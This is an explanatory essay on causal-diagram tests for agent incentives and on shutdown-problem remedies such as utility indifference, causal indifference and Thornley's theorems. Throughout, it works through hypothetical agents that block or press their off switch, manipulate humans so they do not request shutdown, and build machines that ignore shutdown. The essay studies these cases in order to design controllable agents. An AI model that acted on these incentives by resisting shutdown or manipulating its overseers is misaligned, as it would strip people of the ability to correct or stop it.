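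Mediation analysts also have a partial answer to the objection that nobody can observe a nested counterfactual. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) replaces the counterfactual with the hypothesis that the treatment has separable components, each with its own route to the outcome. If researchers can find or make such components, they can vary them independently in a randomised trial. *Time-dependent mediators in survival analysis* (2023) applies this idea to statins, with one hypothetical component that lowers cholesterol and another that produces the drug's other effects. In existing data the two always go together, because each patient takes the whole drug or none of it.

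These components closely resemble the two copies of the agent's decision, and software may be easier to split than a drug. A designer who runs the agent in a simulator could send "block" to the code that applies the penalty and "leave" to the code that moves the button. The designer could then average the score over many runs, which would give 4, without reasoning about two worlds at once.

This works only if the effects are separable. Suppose the agent blocks the button by cutting the power to the room, which also slows its own work. A copy of the decision that acted only through the button would need the power off for the button and on for the agent. A simulator could fake that by feeding the button's code a false reading, but nobody could do it in a real room.

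### The graphical test

*Agent Incentives* proves that a graph with a single decision admits an ICI on a variable X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility that passes through X:

$$D \to \cdots \to X \to \cdots \to U.$$

X may also be the utility at the end of the path, since an agent that can affect its utility trivially has an incentive to control it. The button graph contains the path D → B → U, so it admits an ICI on B. It has no path from D to W, so no model with this graph has an ICI on W.

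Carey and colleagues apply the test to a larger version of the lecture example. Attendance and test performance pass. Student illness and the number of graduate students in the class affect attendance, but fail because the lecturer's decision does not affect them. The reviews of the lecturer's latest paper also fail, because the decision does not affect them and changing them would not raise test scores.

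In the content recommender example from *Agent Incentives*, where the system chooses posts to maximise clicks, the ICI test is also more selective than the older test for value of control. The older test could not rule out even the opinions users held before they saw any posts. Only two variables admit an ICI, the clicks and the users' opinions after the posts have influenced them, and the system's designers would worry about the second.

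*MONA* (2025) applies the theorem to its method for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for its actions. Ordinarily, the rewards from all later steps count towards an action, so paths run from the action through every later state to a reward, and the diagram admits an ICI on all of those states. In MONA, only the reward for the action's own step and an overseer's approval count towards it. States after the one the action directly produces still depend on the action, but no path leads from them to a reward that counts towards it. By the theorem, the diagram therefore admits an ICI only on the directly produced state and on the reward and approval that follow from it.

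### Proving the test sound and complete

To prove soundness, suppose the graph has no directed path from D through X to a utility. Then either no path leads from D to X or no path leads from X to a utility, since two such paths would join to make one. Each possibility rules out an ICI:

- Without a path from D to X, the decision cannot move X. For any values $\varepsilon$ of the background variables, $X_d(\varepsilon) = X(\varepsilon)$. Replacing X with $X_d$ gives it the value it already had, so $U_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = U(\varepsilon)$.
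- Without a path from X to a utility, moving X changes nothing the agent scores. $U_x(\varepsilon) = U(\varepsilon)$ for every value x, including whatever value $X_d(\varepsilon)$ happens to be.

Utility is therefore the same in every background, so its expected value is the same in every context and for every d. The two sides of the definition are equal, so there is no ICI.

This argument does not require the agent's policy to be optimal. If X fails the test, even a badly trained agent neither gains nor loses through its effect on X. The corresponding proof for value of control does require an optimal policy, because it relies on the agent ignoring useless observations. An agent that needlessly consulted the button's colour might score differently after somebody repainted the button. A negative result from the ICI test depends only on the graph being right, so it is a stronger guarantee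 when nobody knows how capable the agent is.

To prove completeness, we need to show that every graph with the path has a model with an ICI on X. Let the decision be 0 or 1, let each later variable on the path copy the one before it, and set everything off the path to 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which yields 1. Under d = 0, X would have been 0. If X took that value, the variables after it would copy the 0 through to the utility. So $U_{X_d}$ is 0 while U is 1, and there is an ICI on X.

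Applied to the button graph, this construction gives a model in which the agent scores a point for pressing its own button. The overseer's wish and the direct arrow from the decision to utility have no effect. This is not a realistic shutdown problem, but completeness only requires that some such model exists. The proof is much shorter than the one for value of control, which needed a row of hidden coins to make an observation useful. Here, the path starts at the decision and never returns to it, so the agent doesn't need to learn anything.

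### Sets of variables

In 2024, Carey extended the definition and the theorem from one variable to a set of variables. The nested counterfactual simultaneously gives every variable in the set the value it would have had under d. A graph admits an ICI on the set if and only if a directed path from the decision to a utility passes through at least one variable in the set.

A set of variables can have an ICI even if none of its members does. Suppose the agent stops only if two buttons are both down. The overseer presses both or neither, and the agent can give up one point to block both. It does so and scores 9. If only the first button behaved as if the agent hadn't blocked it, the second would still be blocked, so the agent would keep running and score 9. The same is true of the second button. If both behaved as if the agent hadn't blocked them, it would average 4. Someone who checked one button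 at a time would conclude that the agent had nothing to gain through either.

The graphical test avoids this problem. Each button lies on its own path from the decision to utility, so the graph admits an ICI on each one separately. More generally, if no variable in a set passes the test alone, the set does not pass either. A designer can therefore check variables one by one when working only from the graph, but not when calculating with a particular model.

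Both halves of the proof extend to sets of variables with small changes. For soundness, Carey first discards the members of the set that the decision cannot reach, because they keep their old values. If the set fails the test, the remaining members have no path to a utility, so changing them cannot affect it. For completeness, each variable on the path again copies the one before it, but the path may now pass through several members of the set. The nested counterfactual fixes all of them, so only the last one determines what reaches the utility. With d = 0, that member is 0, and utility falls from 1 to 0 as before.

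### Comparing the two concepts

Every variable that passes the ICI test also passes the test for value of control. The value of control test removes only the links from nonrequisite observations into the decision. If X lies downstream of the decision, a path from X to a utility cannot go back through the decision, because that would create a loop. Removing the links therefore leaves the path intact.

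A variable can admit positive value of control without admitting an ICI, as the overseer's wish and the memo both do. The memo admits no ICI because the agent reads it before deciding. An agent with a single decision can never have an ICI on something it observes, because its decision comes too late to change it. An agent that first doctored a memo and then acted on it would be making two decisions, which this theorem doesn't cover.

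*Agent Incentives* presents the ICI as a refinement of value of control to variables the agent can influence, and Everitt, Fox and colleagues also call it a refinement. That description is accurate for the graphical tests but misleading for particular models, where a variable can have either one without the other. The table shows both for the button, calculated from the definitions, in four models that share the original four-arrow graph.

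| Model | Best decision and its expected utility | Value of control of the button | Expected utility if only the button behaved as under the other decision | ICI on the button? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking costs 0 | Block, 10 | 0 | 5 | Yes |
| Blocking costs 1 | Block, 9 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| Blocking costs 6 | Leave, 5 | 5 | 10 | Yes |
| Agent can move to a backup machine | Move, 9 | 1 | 9 | No |

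When the agent loses no points by blocking the button, the value of control is zero because the agent already has all the control it could use. But it gets 10 points only because its decision affects the button, and without that effect it would average 5. The ICI captures this dependence, but the value of control does not.

The backup machine is the opposite case. If the agent could keep the button up without losing points, it could stay where it was and score 10, one point more than it otherwise would. The button therefore has positive value of control, but there is no ICI because the agent's utility no longer depends on the button once the agent has moved.

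Across the first three rows, the value of control rises from 0 to 5 as the penalty rises from 0 to 6, while the difference that the ICI depends on stays at 5 points. The value of control rises because the agent's own means of controlling the button carry a larger penalty, which makes an alternative without a penalty more attractive.

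## Does a control incentive mean that the agent will interfere?

A control incentive does not mean that the agent will interfere. When blocking the button loses the agent 6 points, the agent has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the button but still does best by leaving it alone.

A positive result from the graphical test is even weaker evidence that the agent will interfere. It means only that some model with the graph has an ICI, and that model may be very different from the real system. A negative result means that no model with the graph has one, so Carey describes such tests as definitive in only one direction. A designer who trusts the diagram can act on a negative result immediately, but a positive result is only a reason to find out the real system's parameters.

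### Strength and direction

The incentive might be tiny. If the overseer wants to stop the agent with probability p, the agent's effect on the button is worth 10p points to the agent. That is 5 points when p is 0.5, but only 0.01 when p is one in a thousand. There is an ICI in both cases, but in the second case an agent that loses a point by blocking the button would leave it alone.

The incentive might also favour keeping the button working. Suppose the designers reverse the scoring, so that the agent gets 10 points when the button goes down and none when it stays up, and still loses 1 for blocking. The causal diagram has the same arrows as before. The agent leaves the button alone and averages 5. If the button behaved as if blocked, it would never go down and the agent would score 0, so there is an ICI on the button. The agent has no reason to block the button, but the design still isn't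 safe, because the agent scores more when the overseer presses it.

We also can't predict whether the agent will interfere from the size of the effect alone. The agent's effect on the button is worth 5 points whether the penalty is 1 or 6, but the agent blocks only when the penalty is 1. To predict what it will do, we have to compare those 5 points with everything else that depends on the decision. Carey recommends that researchers start from particular safety problems, because much of the behaviour that matters depends on exactly how one variable responds to another.

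### What the agent is trying to do

Suppose Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would no longer want to start the fire if he were sure of getting the money anyway, but he would want to just as much if something else were going to destroy the car. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) concludes that Bob intends to collect the insurance but not to destroy the car. An agent can also intend the means to its goal. In another of the paper's examples, a robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to stay on, because it would not need to resist if nobody was going to switch it off.

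They build on a definition from Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, a paper with Max Kleiman-Weiner. Let π* be the policy the agent follows and π′ a worse alternative. Now find a set of variables Z such that π′ would do at least as well as π* if Z took the values it has under π*:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U_{Z_{\pi^*}}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U].$$

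The set has to be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would be enough. The agent intends to influence every variable in such a set.

The definition uses sets because an agent can have several reasons for acting. Ward and colleagues imagine a donor who wants to help people, impress her friends and get a tax deduction, but who wouldn't donate for only one of these benefits. Guaranteeing her one benefit might not stop her from donating, but guaranteeing all three would. Donating also puts her on the charity's mailing list, but she doesn't intend that, because the three benefits are enough without it.

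Carey calls this additive intent, because it adds the effect on Z to the alternative policy. A second version, subtractive intent, takes the effect away from the policy the agent follows and checks whether that policy still does better than the alternative. There is subtractive intent if it does not:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{Z_{\pi'}}] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U].$$

Again, Z has to be minimal. The table applies both versions to the button, including the case where the agent can move to a backup machine instead of blocking.

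| Model | What the agent does | Alternative | Alternative, with the button as under the agent's choice | Agent's choice, with the button as under the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking costs 1 | Block, 9 | Leave, 5 | 10 | 4 |
| Blocking costs 6 | Leave, 5 | Block, 4 | −1 | 10 |
| Backup machine | Move, 9 | Stay, 5 | 10 | 9 |

When the penalty is 1, the agent gets 9 by blocking. It would get 10 by leaving the button alone if the button were sure to stay up. If blocking had no effect on the button, it would yield only 4, less than the 5 from leaving the button alone. The agent therefore intends, in both senses, to influence the button.

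When the penalty is 6, neither condition holds. The agent leaves the button alone to avoid the penalty, and if the diagram had a separate node for the penalty, the agent would intend to influence that node instead. The ICI is present whatever the size of the penalty, but the agent blocks the button and intends to influence it when the penalty is below 5, and does neither when it is above 5.

The two versions give different results for the backup machine. The agent has additive intent, because it would stay where it was if the button were sure to stay up, but not subtractive intent, because it scores 9 on the backup machine whatever happens to the button. Carey notes that subtractive intent is closer to the ICI, which also starts from the optimal policy and changes one of its effects, and there is no ICI here either. The additive version seems more useful for predicting that an agent will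 evade its button, since the button is the reason the agent moves.

An agent can intend to influence a variable even when it has no ICI on that variable alone. One example is the agent that stops only if two buttons are both down, and that gives up a point to block them both. It has no ICI on the first button alone, because the second would keep it running. But it has additive intent, because if the first button were sure to stay up, it would leave both alone and score 10 instead of 9. It also has subtractive intent, because losing its effect on both buttons would reduce its score to 4, while losing its effect on just one would not reduce it.

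### Outcomes, alternatives and beliefs

An agent can intend to influence a variable without intending the result. A surgeon who performs a risky operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death if the operation fails. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner deal with this by saying that the agent intends the best outcome it considers possible.

Ward and colleagues object to the older definition of intention because the best outcome may be outside the agent's control. In their example, a video recommender gets its highest score when the user falls asleep with the app running, which sometimes happens but which the recommender can't cause. Under the older definition, the recommender intends this outcome and does not intend the ordinary watching that its recommendations cause.

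Their solution is to guarantee an outcome in as few circumstances as possible. In the button example with a penalty of 1, it is enough to guarantee that the button stays up when the overseer wants to press it. The agent intends the button to stay up in those cases, but not when the overseer doesn't want to press it, because the button would have stayed up anyway. Ward and colleagues prove that, under their definition, an agent intends only outcomes that its decision actually causes according to its own model of the world.

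The answer still depends on which alternatives we compare the action with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Relative to not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, but relative to taking another job at the same pay, he intends only to impress her. The agent with the button has just one alternative, so this ambiguity doesn't arise, but an agent with thousands of possible actions could have different intentions relative to different alternatives.

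Intent also depends on what the agent believes its decision will affect, whereas an ICI concerns what the decision really affects. If an agent unplugs a cable to save electricity, without knowing that the cable connects its shutdown button, it has disabled the button unintentionally. Nobody can reliably read a trained system's beliefs, so Ward and colleagues also define a behavioural version of intent and try it out on language models.

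### Why intent and the ICI share a graphical test

Despite these differences, a graph admits intent to influence a variable under the same condition as it admits an ICI on that variable. There must be a directed path from the decision to a utility that passes through the variable. Ward and colleagues proved this for their definition, and Carey extended the result to additive and subtractive intent.

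The test is sound for much the same reason as before. Without such a path, giving the variable the value it would have had under another policy does not change the agent's score. Any set Z that contained the variable would work equally well without it, and so would not be minimal.

The completeness proof uses the same copying model as for the ICI, where choosing 1 scores 1 and choosing 0 scores 0. If the variable were held at the value it takes when the agent chooses 1, choosing 0 would also score 1, so there is additive intent. If it were held at the value it takes when the agent chooses 0, choosing 1 would score 0, so there is also subtractive intent.

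We need numerical values as well as the graph to distinguish an ICI from intent. For an ICI, the effect through the variable only has to be nonzero, whereas intent requires it to be large enough to close the gap between two policies. The agents with penalties of 1 and 6 have identical graphs, so no graphical test can show which one blocks its button.

This makes negative results more valuable. If a designer shows that an agent has no ICI on a variable, that also rules out any intent to influence the variable, unless the agent believes in a causal link that is missing from the diagram.

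### Side effects

Even when an analysis correctly finds no control incentive on a variable, the agent may still change that variable. Suppose that blocking the button means cutting a circuit that also powers a smoke alarm, A. The diagram gains an arrow D → A, but no arrow leaves A. With a penalty of 1, the agent blocks the button and the alarm loses power, which could leave people in the building without warning of a fire. There is still no ICI on the alarm, no intent to influence it and no value in controlling it, because the agent's score doesn't depend on it.

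Carey introduced impact incentives to cover such cases. The definition requires a baseline policy, a way to measure the distance between values of a variable, and a positive threshold. There is an impact incentive on the variable if every optimal policy moves it further than the threshold from its baseline value, for at least one setting of the background variables. If the baseline is to leave the button alone, there is an impact incentive on the alarm, because the only optimal policy cuts the alarm's power.

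Applied to the button, this definition comes closest to what people usually mean by interference. It doesn't take the agent's reasons into account. With the same baseline, the agent has an impact incentive on the button when the penalty is 1, because blocking keeps the button up when it would otherwise have gone down. The agent has no such incentive when the penalty is 6, because it then follows the baseline.

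A graph admits an impact incentive on a variable if directed paths lead from the decision both to the variable and to a utility. These can be separate paths, such as D → A and D → U. If the decision can't reach the variable, no policy moves it. If the decision can't reach a utility, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, so the agent has no reason to depart from it. When both paths exist, a model can copy the decision to both the variable and the utility, so the agent can't score well without moving the variable.

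This test rules out few variables. If the decision affects some utility, every variable downstream of the decision passes, so a variable usually fails only because the agent cannot affect it.

An impact measure is a proposed remedy for side effects that penalises the agent for moving a variable away from its baseline. Suppose the agent loses 6 points if the alarm is off. Blocking the button would now score only 3, so the agent leaves it alone and scores 5. But the penalty adds an arrow from A to U, which completes the path D → A → U. The agent now has an ICI on the alarm, because it would score −1 if it left the button alone and the alarm lost power anyway. The agent also intends to influence the alarm, since it would block the button and score 9 if the alarm were sure to stay on.

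Carey points out that under an impact measure, an agent that previously had no stake in a variable will try to keep it near its baseline. The designers wanted this, but the choice of baseline matters. If the agent loses points whenever the alarm is off, it would gain by stopping a technician from switching the alarm off for a test. If it loses points only when the alarm differs from how it would have been had the agent left the button alone, it has no reason to prevent the test, because the test is part of the baseline.

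The second kind of baseline requires working out what would have happened. Carey suggests avoiding this by comparing the probability distributions that the two policies produce, which experiments can measure. This comparison is cruder, because a recommender could swap the opinions of two equally large groups of users, changing many users' minds, without changing the overall distribution.

### How often is an admitted incentive present?

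In June 2024, Carey wrote that nobody had yet established how often the incentives that a causal diagram admits are actually present. Like Everitt and colleagues in 2019, Carey suggested adapting Meek's theorem to show that they almost always are.

There is good reason to expect such a result for the ICI. Suppose the agent gains v points when the button stays up, and the overseer wants to stop it with probability p. The agent's effect on the button is then worth vp points, which is zero only if v or p is zero. If both numbers are drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability of that is zero. In larger models where each variable has finitely many values, the effect of switching between two given policies is a polynomial in the probabilities and payoffs. Unless that polynomial is zero everywhere, values drawn at random from a continuous range have probability zero of making it zero.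 A full proof would also have to deal with ties between optimal policies and with agents that observe something before they decide.

However, the agent intends to influence the button only if vp is greater than the penalty for blocking it. If v is 10 and the penalty is 1, p has to be above 0.1, so every probability between 0 and 0.1 gives a model with an instrumental control incentive (ICI) but no intent, even though the graph admits intent.

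A theorem about the ICI would therefore have limited use. It would show that exact zeros are rare, but an effect of a hundredth of a point would still count as an incentive. It would also apply to models chosen at random, whereas engineers often create exact zeros on purpose, for example by putting a shutdown button on a circuit that the agent's commands cannot reach. In that case the designer should delete the arrow from D to B, and the test will correctly rule out an ICI on the button. Once every arrow in the diagram stands for a real effect, most false alarms will come from incentives that exist but either are too weak to change the agent's decision or give it a reason to leave the button alone.

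## When does an agent gain by controlling its off switch?

An agent can gain by controlling its off switch whenever its score depends on whether someone uses the switch. In the button example, the arrow from B to U represents this dependence. Designers have tried to remove it mainly by rewarding the agent for being shut down or by scoring the agent as if it had no effect on the button.

### The shutdown diagram

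The button in the example stops the agent directly. Many systems instead receive a request to stop and then have to act on it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, draw this more general situation as a chain:

$$D_1 \to H \to D_2 \to S \to U.$$

$D_1$ is what the agent does before anyone asks it to stop, H is the human's request, $D_2$ is the agent's response, and S is whether the agent has shut down. U is the human's utility here, because Carey and Everitt want to know whether shutdown protects the human. Their example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. The chatbot could steer the conversation so that the user never asks to stop ($D_1$), or respond to a request to stop by opening a new chat window ($D_2$).

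The diagram separates $D_2$ from S because an obedient agent may still be unable to stop. If it has handed work to other agents, S counts as a shutdown only once they have stopped too. Someone might also cut the agent's power, in which case the request takes effect whatever the agent decides.

To find the agent's incentives, we replace the human's utility with the agent's own reward, R. Shutdown usually prevents the agent from completing its task, so the graph for an ordinary task objective has an arrow from S to R. This puts the request on a path from the early decision to the reward, $D_1 \to H \to D_2 \to S \to R$. The theorem about instrumental control incentives (ICIs) covers only graphs with one decision, but if we fix the agent's rule for $D_2$, $D_2$ becomes an ordinary variable and the theorem applies to $D_1$. The graph therefore admits an ICI on the request.

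Whether an agent has this incentive depends on its rule for $D_2$. An agent that can ignore requests without penalty has no reason to influence them. The incentive arises when the designers make it obey. Hudson (2025) illustrates this in *Corrigibility Transformation* with an agent that walks across a grid to a target. On the way it must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere on the grid disables such requests. By default, the agent walks straight to the target and refuses to shut down. If the designers forbid refusals, it detours to press the button first. If they reward it for shutting down, it loops back over the tile to trigger a request.

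### Paying the agent for being shut down

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists five things its authors want from an agent's utility function. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, and it should neither stop people from pressing the button nor cause them to press it. Any new agents it builds should also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should carry out its task.

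A large enough penalty for tampering stops the agent from blocking its off switch, but the instrumental control incentive (ICI) remains. Soares and colleagues object that such an agent would gain by finding a form of interference that the penalty doesn't cover. They consider it a mistake to build a system that searches for one, even if the designers expect the search to fail.

Utility indifference tries to remove the reason for the search. It gives the agent extra utility when it is shut down, to make up for what it loses by stopping. If the agent gets f points when the button goes down, its utility in the button example becomes

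$$U = 10(1-B) + fB - cD = 10 + (f-10)B - cD.$$

Let c = 1, and suppose the agent can also press its own button, which loses it 1 point as well. Its expected utilities are:

| Payment on shutdown | Leave the button | Block it | Press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.5 | 9 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 13 | 11.5 | 9 | 12 |

With a payment of 10, the agent does best to leave the button alone. At 7 it blocks the button, because running is still worth more than stopping, and at 13 it presses the button itself. Soares and colleagues prove that both failures occur more generally. If the agent can make a press less likely, it will do so when the payment is low enough, even if the action itself reduces its utility. The same holds for making a press more likely when the payment is high enough.

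The compensation doesn't have to be exact. In this example, the agent does best by leaving the button alone if the compensation is anywhere between 8 and 12 points. In general the range runs from 10 − 2c to 10 + 2c, where c is the number of points the agent loses by tampering, so a smaller loss narrows the range. If c is 0.01, the compensation has to be between 9.98 and 10.02.

We can delete the arrow from B to U only if the payment f is exactly 10, because then the term containing B disappears and the utility is 10 − cD. The agent then has no ICI on the button, whatever the penalty and whatever the overseer wants. At f = 9, the agent still leaves the button alone and averages 9.5, but it would get 10 if the button behaved as if blocked. It therefore still has an ICI on the button, and would block it if the penalty for doing so were small enough.

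Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose deliberately building agents that want to be shut down. If such an agent escaped human control, it would switch itself off instead of doing harm, which would also warn people that it had become capable of escaping. Soares and colleagues object that an agent that can't reach its own off switch might do something harmful to make people press it. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is less serious than it looks.

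### A payment that is right only on average

In the button example, a fixed payment works because running always earns 10. In a changing world, the payment would need to change too. For example, if the agent found a way to earn 20 by running and the payment stayed at 10, it would average 15 by leaving the button alone and 19 by blocking it.

Soares and colleagues therefore let the payment depend on what the agent has done. Let $U_N$ be the utility function for the normal task and $U_S$ the one for shutting down properly. If the agent's first action is a, the payment on top of $U_S$ is

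$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a].$$

The agent's expected utility is then $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a]$ whether or not anyone presses the button. Until it sees what happens to the button, it acts exactly like an agent that pursues the normal task and is certain that nobody will press it.

This can give an agent a reason to arrange its own shutdown after bad news. In an example by Soares and colleagues, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, its expected utility is 5. It can instead build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button is then left unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given "not pressed" is 10. The payment after tails rises to match, so the agent gets 10 either way, which is 5 more than it expects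 from watching.

Fixing the payment at 5, the average value of the toss, wouldn't solve this. The agent with the arm would get 10 after heads and 5 after tails, an average of 7.5. If a payment is right only on average, the agent can gain by choosing when to collect it.

Carey and Everitt state that utility indifference removes the instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the instruction, and their diagram of the agent shows no influence of $D_1$ on H. That diagram isn't always accurate. The agent with the arm scores 10 but would average 5 if the button behaved as if there were no arm, so the agent has an ICI on the button. The diagram is right only if the agent learns nothing else about its prospects from the fact that nobody pressed the button.

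Armstrong was more cautious on this point in the original proposal, *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagined an AI with explosives attached that a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, could set off. The adjustment makes the AI value both results of the measurement equally, given everything that happened before it. Armstrong preferred a quantum event partly because its probability stays constant. If the AI could work out in advance that one result was impossible, calculating the adjustment would require dividing zero by zero. The arm creates this situation, since the button never stays up after tails. But a shutdown button is useful only if a person decides when to press it, and an agent can influence a person much more easily than a quantum measurement.

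### Scoring the agent as if someone else set the button

Causal indifference intervenes on the button instead of conditioning on the observation that nobody pressed it. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (Taylor, 2016) describes it using a three-sided die that the agent can't see. Very rarely, the die activates a hidden mechanism that holds the button up or, equally rarely, one that pushes it down. Otherwise, the button works normally. The agent's score counts only the two rare cases, in which nothing the agent does to the button makes any difference. It uses the normal task utility when the button is held up and the shutdown utility when the button is pushed down.

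The die is only a device for explaining the idea. Designers could calculate the same score directly from a causal model:

$$q\,\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid do(B=0)] + (1-q)\,\mathbb{E}[U_S \mid do(B=1)],$$

where q is the weight on normal running. In the diagram, this cuts the arrow from the decision to the button. The button still affects the score, but it no longer lies on a path from the decision, so there is no ICI on it.

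In the button example with equal weights, if shutting down is worth 0, leaving the button alone scores 10 with the button held up and 0 with it held down, for an average of 5. Blocking scores 9 and −1, for an average of 4. If shutting down were worth 7 or 13, both averages would rise by the same amount, and leaving the button alone would still score one point more. Causal indifference therefore doesn't need a compensating reward of an exact size. It also handles the coin and the arm, because holding the button up doesn't change how the coin lands.

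Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, apply a similar idea to a robot at a concert. The robot gives wristbands at the door to people it thinks are adults, then works at the bar, where it gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses a point for serving someone without one. A human checks the ID of one customer in a hundred and corrects mistakes, and the robot loses a point for each. The expected loss is less than a hundredth of a point per customer, so the robot gives everybody a wristband to sell more drinks. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event "riggable" if the agent can change its probability, as the robot can here. Their solution counts a drink only if the human checked that customer, and scores it by the ID instead of the wristband. The robot can't rig a customer's age, so it does best to give wristbands and drinks only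 to people it believes are adults.

### What an indifferent agent neglects

An agent whose score doesn't depend on its off button also has no reason to maintain the button. Suppose the button's cable is loose and fixing it would lose the agent a tenth of a point. An agent that scores 10 whether or not the button works will leave the cable loose. A causally indifferent agent will maintain the mechanism that carries out a shutdown request, because its score includes a case where the request has already arrived. But this gives it no reason to maintain the mechanism that lets people make the request.

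Indifference also prevents tampering only if tampering loses the agent points. If blocking the button gained the agent a point instead of losing it one, an agent with the exact payment would get 11 by blocking and 10 by leaving the button alone, so it would block. A causally indifferent agent would block too. Neither would have an ICI on the button, but both would disable it as a side effect, much as the agent in the earlier example cut the power to a smoke alarm.

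Carey and Everitt construct a case like this in which both kinds of agent manipulate the human. The manipulation gives the agent some reward that doesn't depend on the shutdown request, and it sometimes keeps the human from requesting a shutdown they would want. The agent obeys every request it gets, but the human's average utility is still −0.25, and they would have done at least as well by shutting the agent down. To prove that the two methods are safe, Carey and Everitt have to assume that an indifferent agent leaves people able to recognise when they should stop it. They therefore define a stronger requirement on behaviour, shutdown instructability, which includes keeping the human able to give the right instruction.

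The methods differ when an agent creates new agents. Suppose an agent writes the software for some heavy machinery, and making the machines respond to the shutdown button would reduce its utility by 0.01. If the machines kept running after a shutdown, the shutdown utility would be −100 instead of 0. Utility indifference would then add 110 to the shutdown utility, so the agent would get 10 whether or not anyone pressed the button. With machines that stop, it would get only 9.99. It therefore builds machines that don't stop, and Soares and colleagues prove that it would do so however much damage they caused after a shutdown. Under causal indifference with equal weights, machines that don't stop score −45 and machines that do score about 5, so the agent builds machines that stop.

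Taylor identifies two other problems with causal indifference. The first is that the agent takes bad bets, because it acts as if the button's position had nothing to do with what people want. Suppose a bet applies only if the button stays up. It pays 2 points if the overseer wanted to press the button and loses 1 if they didn't. An agent that leaves the button alone can never win this bet. But the agent calculates the bet's value as if an outside mechanism held the button up. The overseer would then want to press it half the time, so the agent gets a value of half a point and accepts.

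The other problem is that people may have more than one way to stop the agent. If the button fails, they may try something more drastic, such as the bombs in Taylor's example. The agent's score includes cases where a mechanism holds the button up while people are trying to press it, so the agent gains by making sure they don't then use the bombs, perhaps by manipulating them. In the diagram, the method cuts the path through the button but leaves the path through the bombs.

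### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson's method relies on the fact that an agent has no reason to prevent requests it can freely refuse. The agent can actually refuse a shutdown, without penalty. Its reward for each action is the long-run value it predicts for that action if it refuses, and accepting adds a small bonus. The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses, and no later reward counts.

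With a bonus of 0.1, the choices in the button example have these rewards:

| | Refuse any shutdown | Accept any shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 10 | 10.1 |
| Block the button | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent leaves the button alone and accepts the shutdown. The rewards in the right-hand column equal those from an exact payment plus the bonus, but the designers don't have to calculate the payment. The button can't be on a path from the decision to the reward, because the agent receives its reward before anything happens to the button. The agent also gains nothing from the arm, since an agent that refuses shutdowns gets the same 5 points from the coin with or without the arm.

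Hudson proves that the agent performs as well as the original agent until a shutdown request arrives, and an extension of the method covers any new agents the agent builds. But the method doesn't discourage tampering that takes no effort or resources, so disrupting the button has to take at least a little. The method also requires designers to build in a way to refuse shutdown, which the agent will be able to use if training leaves the old goal in place instead of instilling the new one.

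### Thornley's theorems

The arguments so far assume that the agent has a numerical utility function and maximises expected utility. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) raises a similar worry without either assumption and without a graph. Its agent has preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over everything that might happen. The agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and these actions change only the probability of a press.

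The first theorem assumes six conditions:

- **Option Set Independence:** the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
- **Backward Induction:** it evaluates an action by predicting what it would choose or get at the next step.
- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation:** it doesn't mind tampering in itself.
- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries:** it doesn't mind moving probability between lotteries it is indifferent between.
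- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Better Chances:** it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y.

Under these conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay up will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers the button to go down will try to cause one. Either action makes the outcome the agent prefers more likely, and nothing else about the action matters to the agent. This corresponds to the button example with no penalty for tampering.

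An agent could escape this theorem by having no preference about the button. The second theorem shows how rarely that can happen if the agent's preferences are also complete, which means that for any two lotteries it either prefers one or is indifferent. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and prefers more facts when the length is the same. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short life and 2 in a long one, it must prefer 4 in a short life to 2 in a long one. Each short life can therefore tie with at most one long life, so at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs are ties, and the agent has a preference in the rest. In the button example, a payment of exactly 10 creates the same kind of tie, and any other payment breaks it.

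The third theorem covers cases where the agent must give something up to tamper with its off switch. Suppose the agent would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, which seems modestly patient for a useful agent. Suppose also that it places no value on an extra day in which it finds nothing. It must then prefer finding nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today and being shut down overnight, so it would give up today's 50 facts to prevent the shutdown. A more patient agent would give up more.

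Thornley's theorems predict what the agent will do, whereas a graph shows only that an incentive is possible. But they assume that the agent's preferences are consistent in the ways listed and that it believes it can change the probability of a press. The graphical test can rule out an ICI without either assumption. The graph also shows which other variables the agent might use, such as the bombs in Taylor's example, while Thornley's setting contains only the button.

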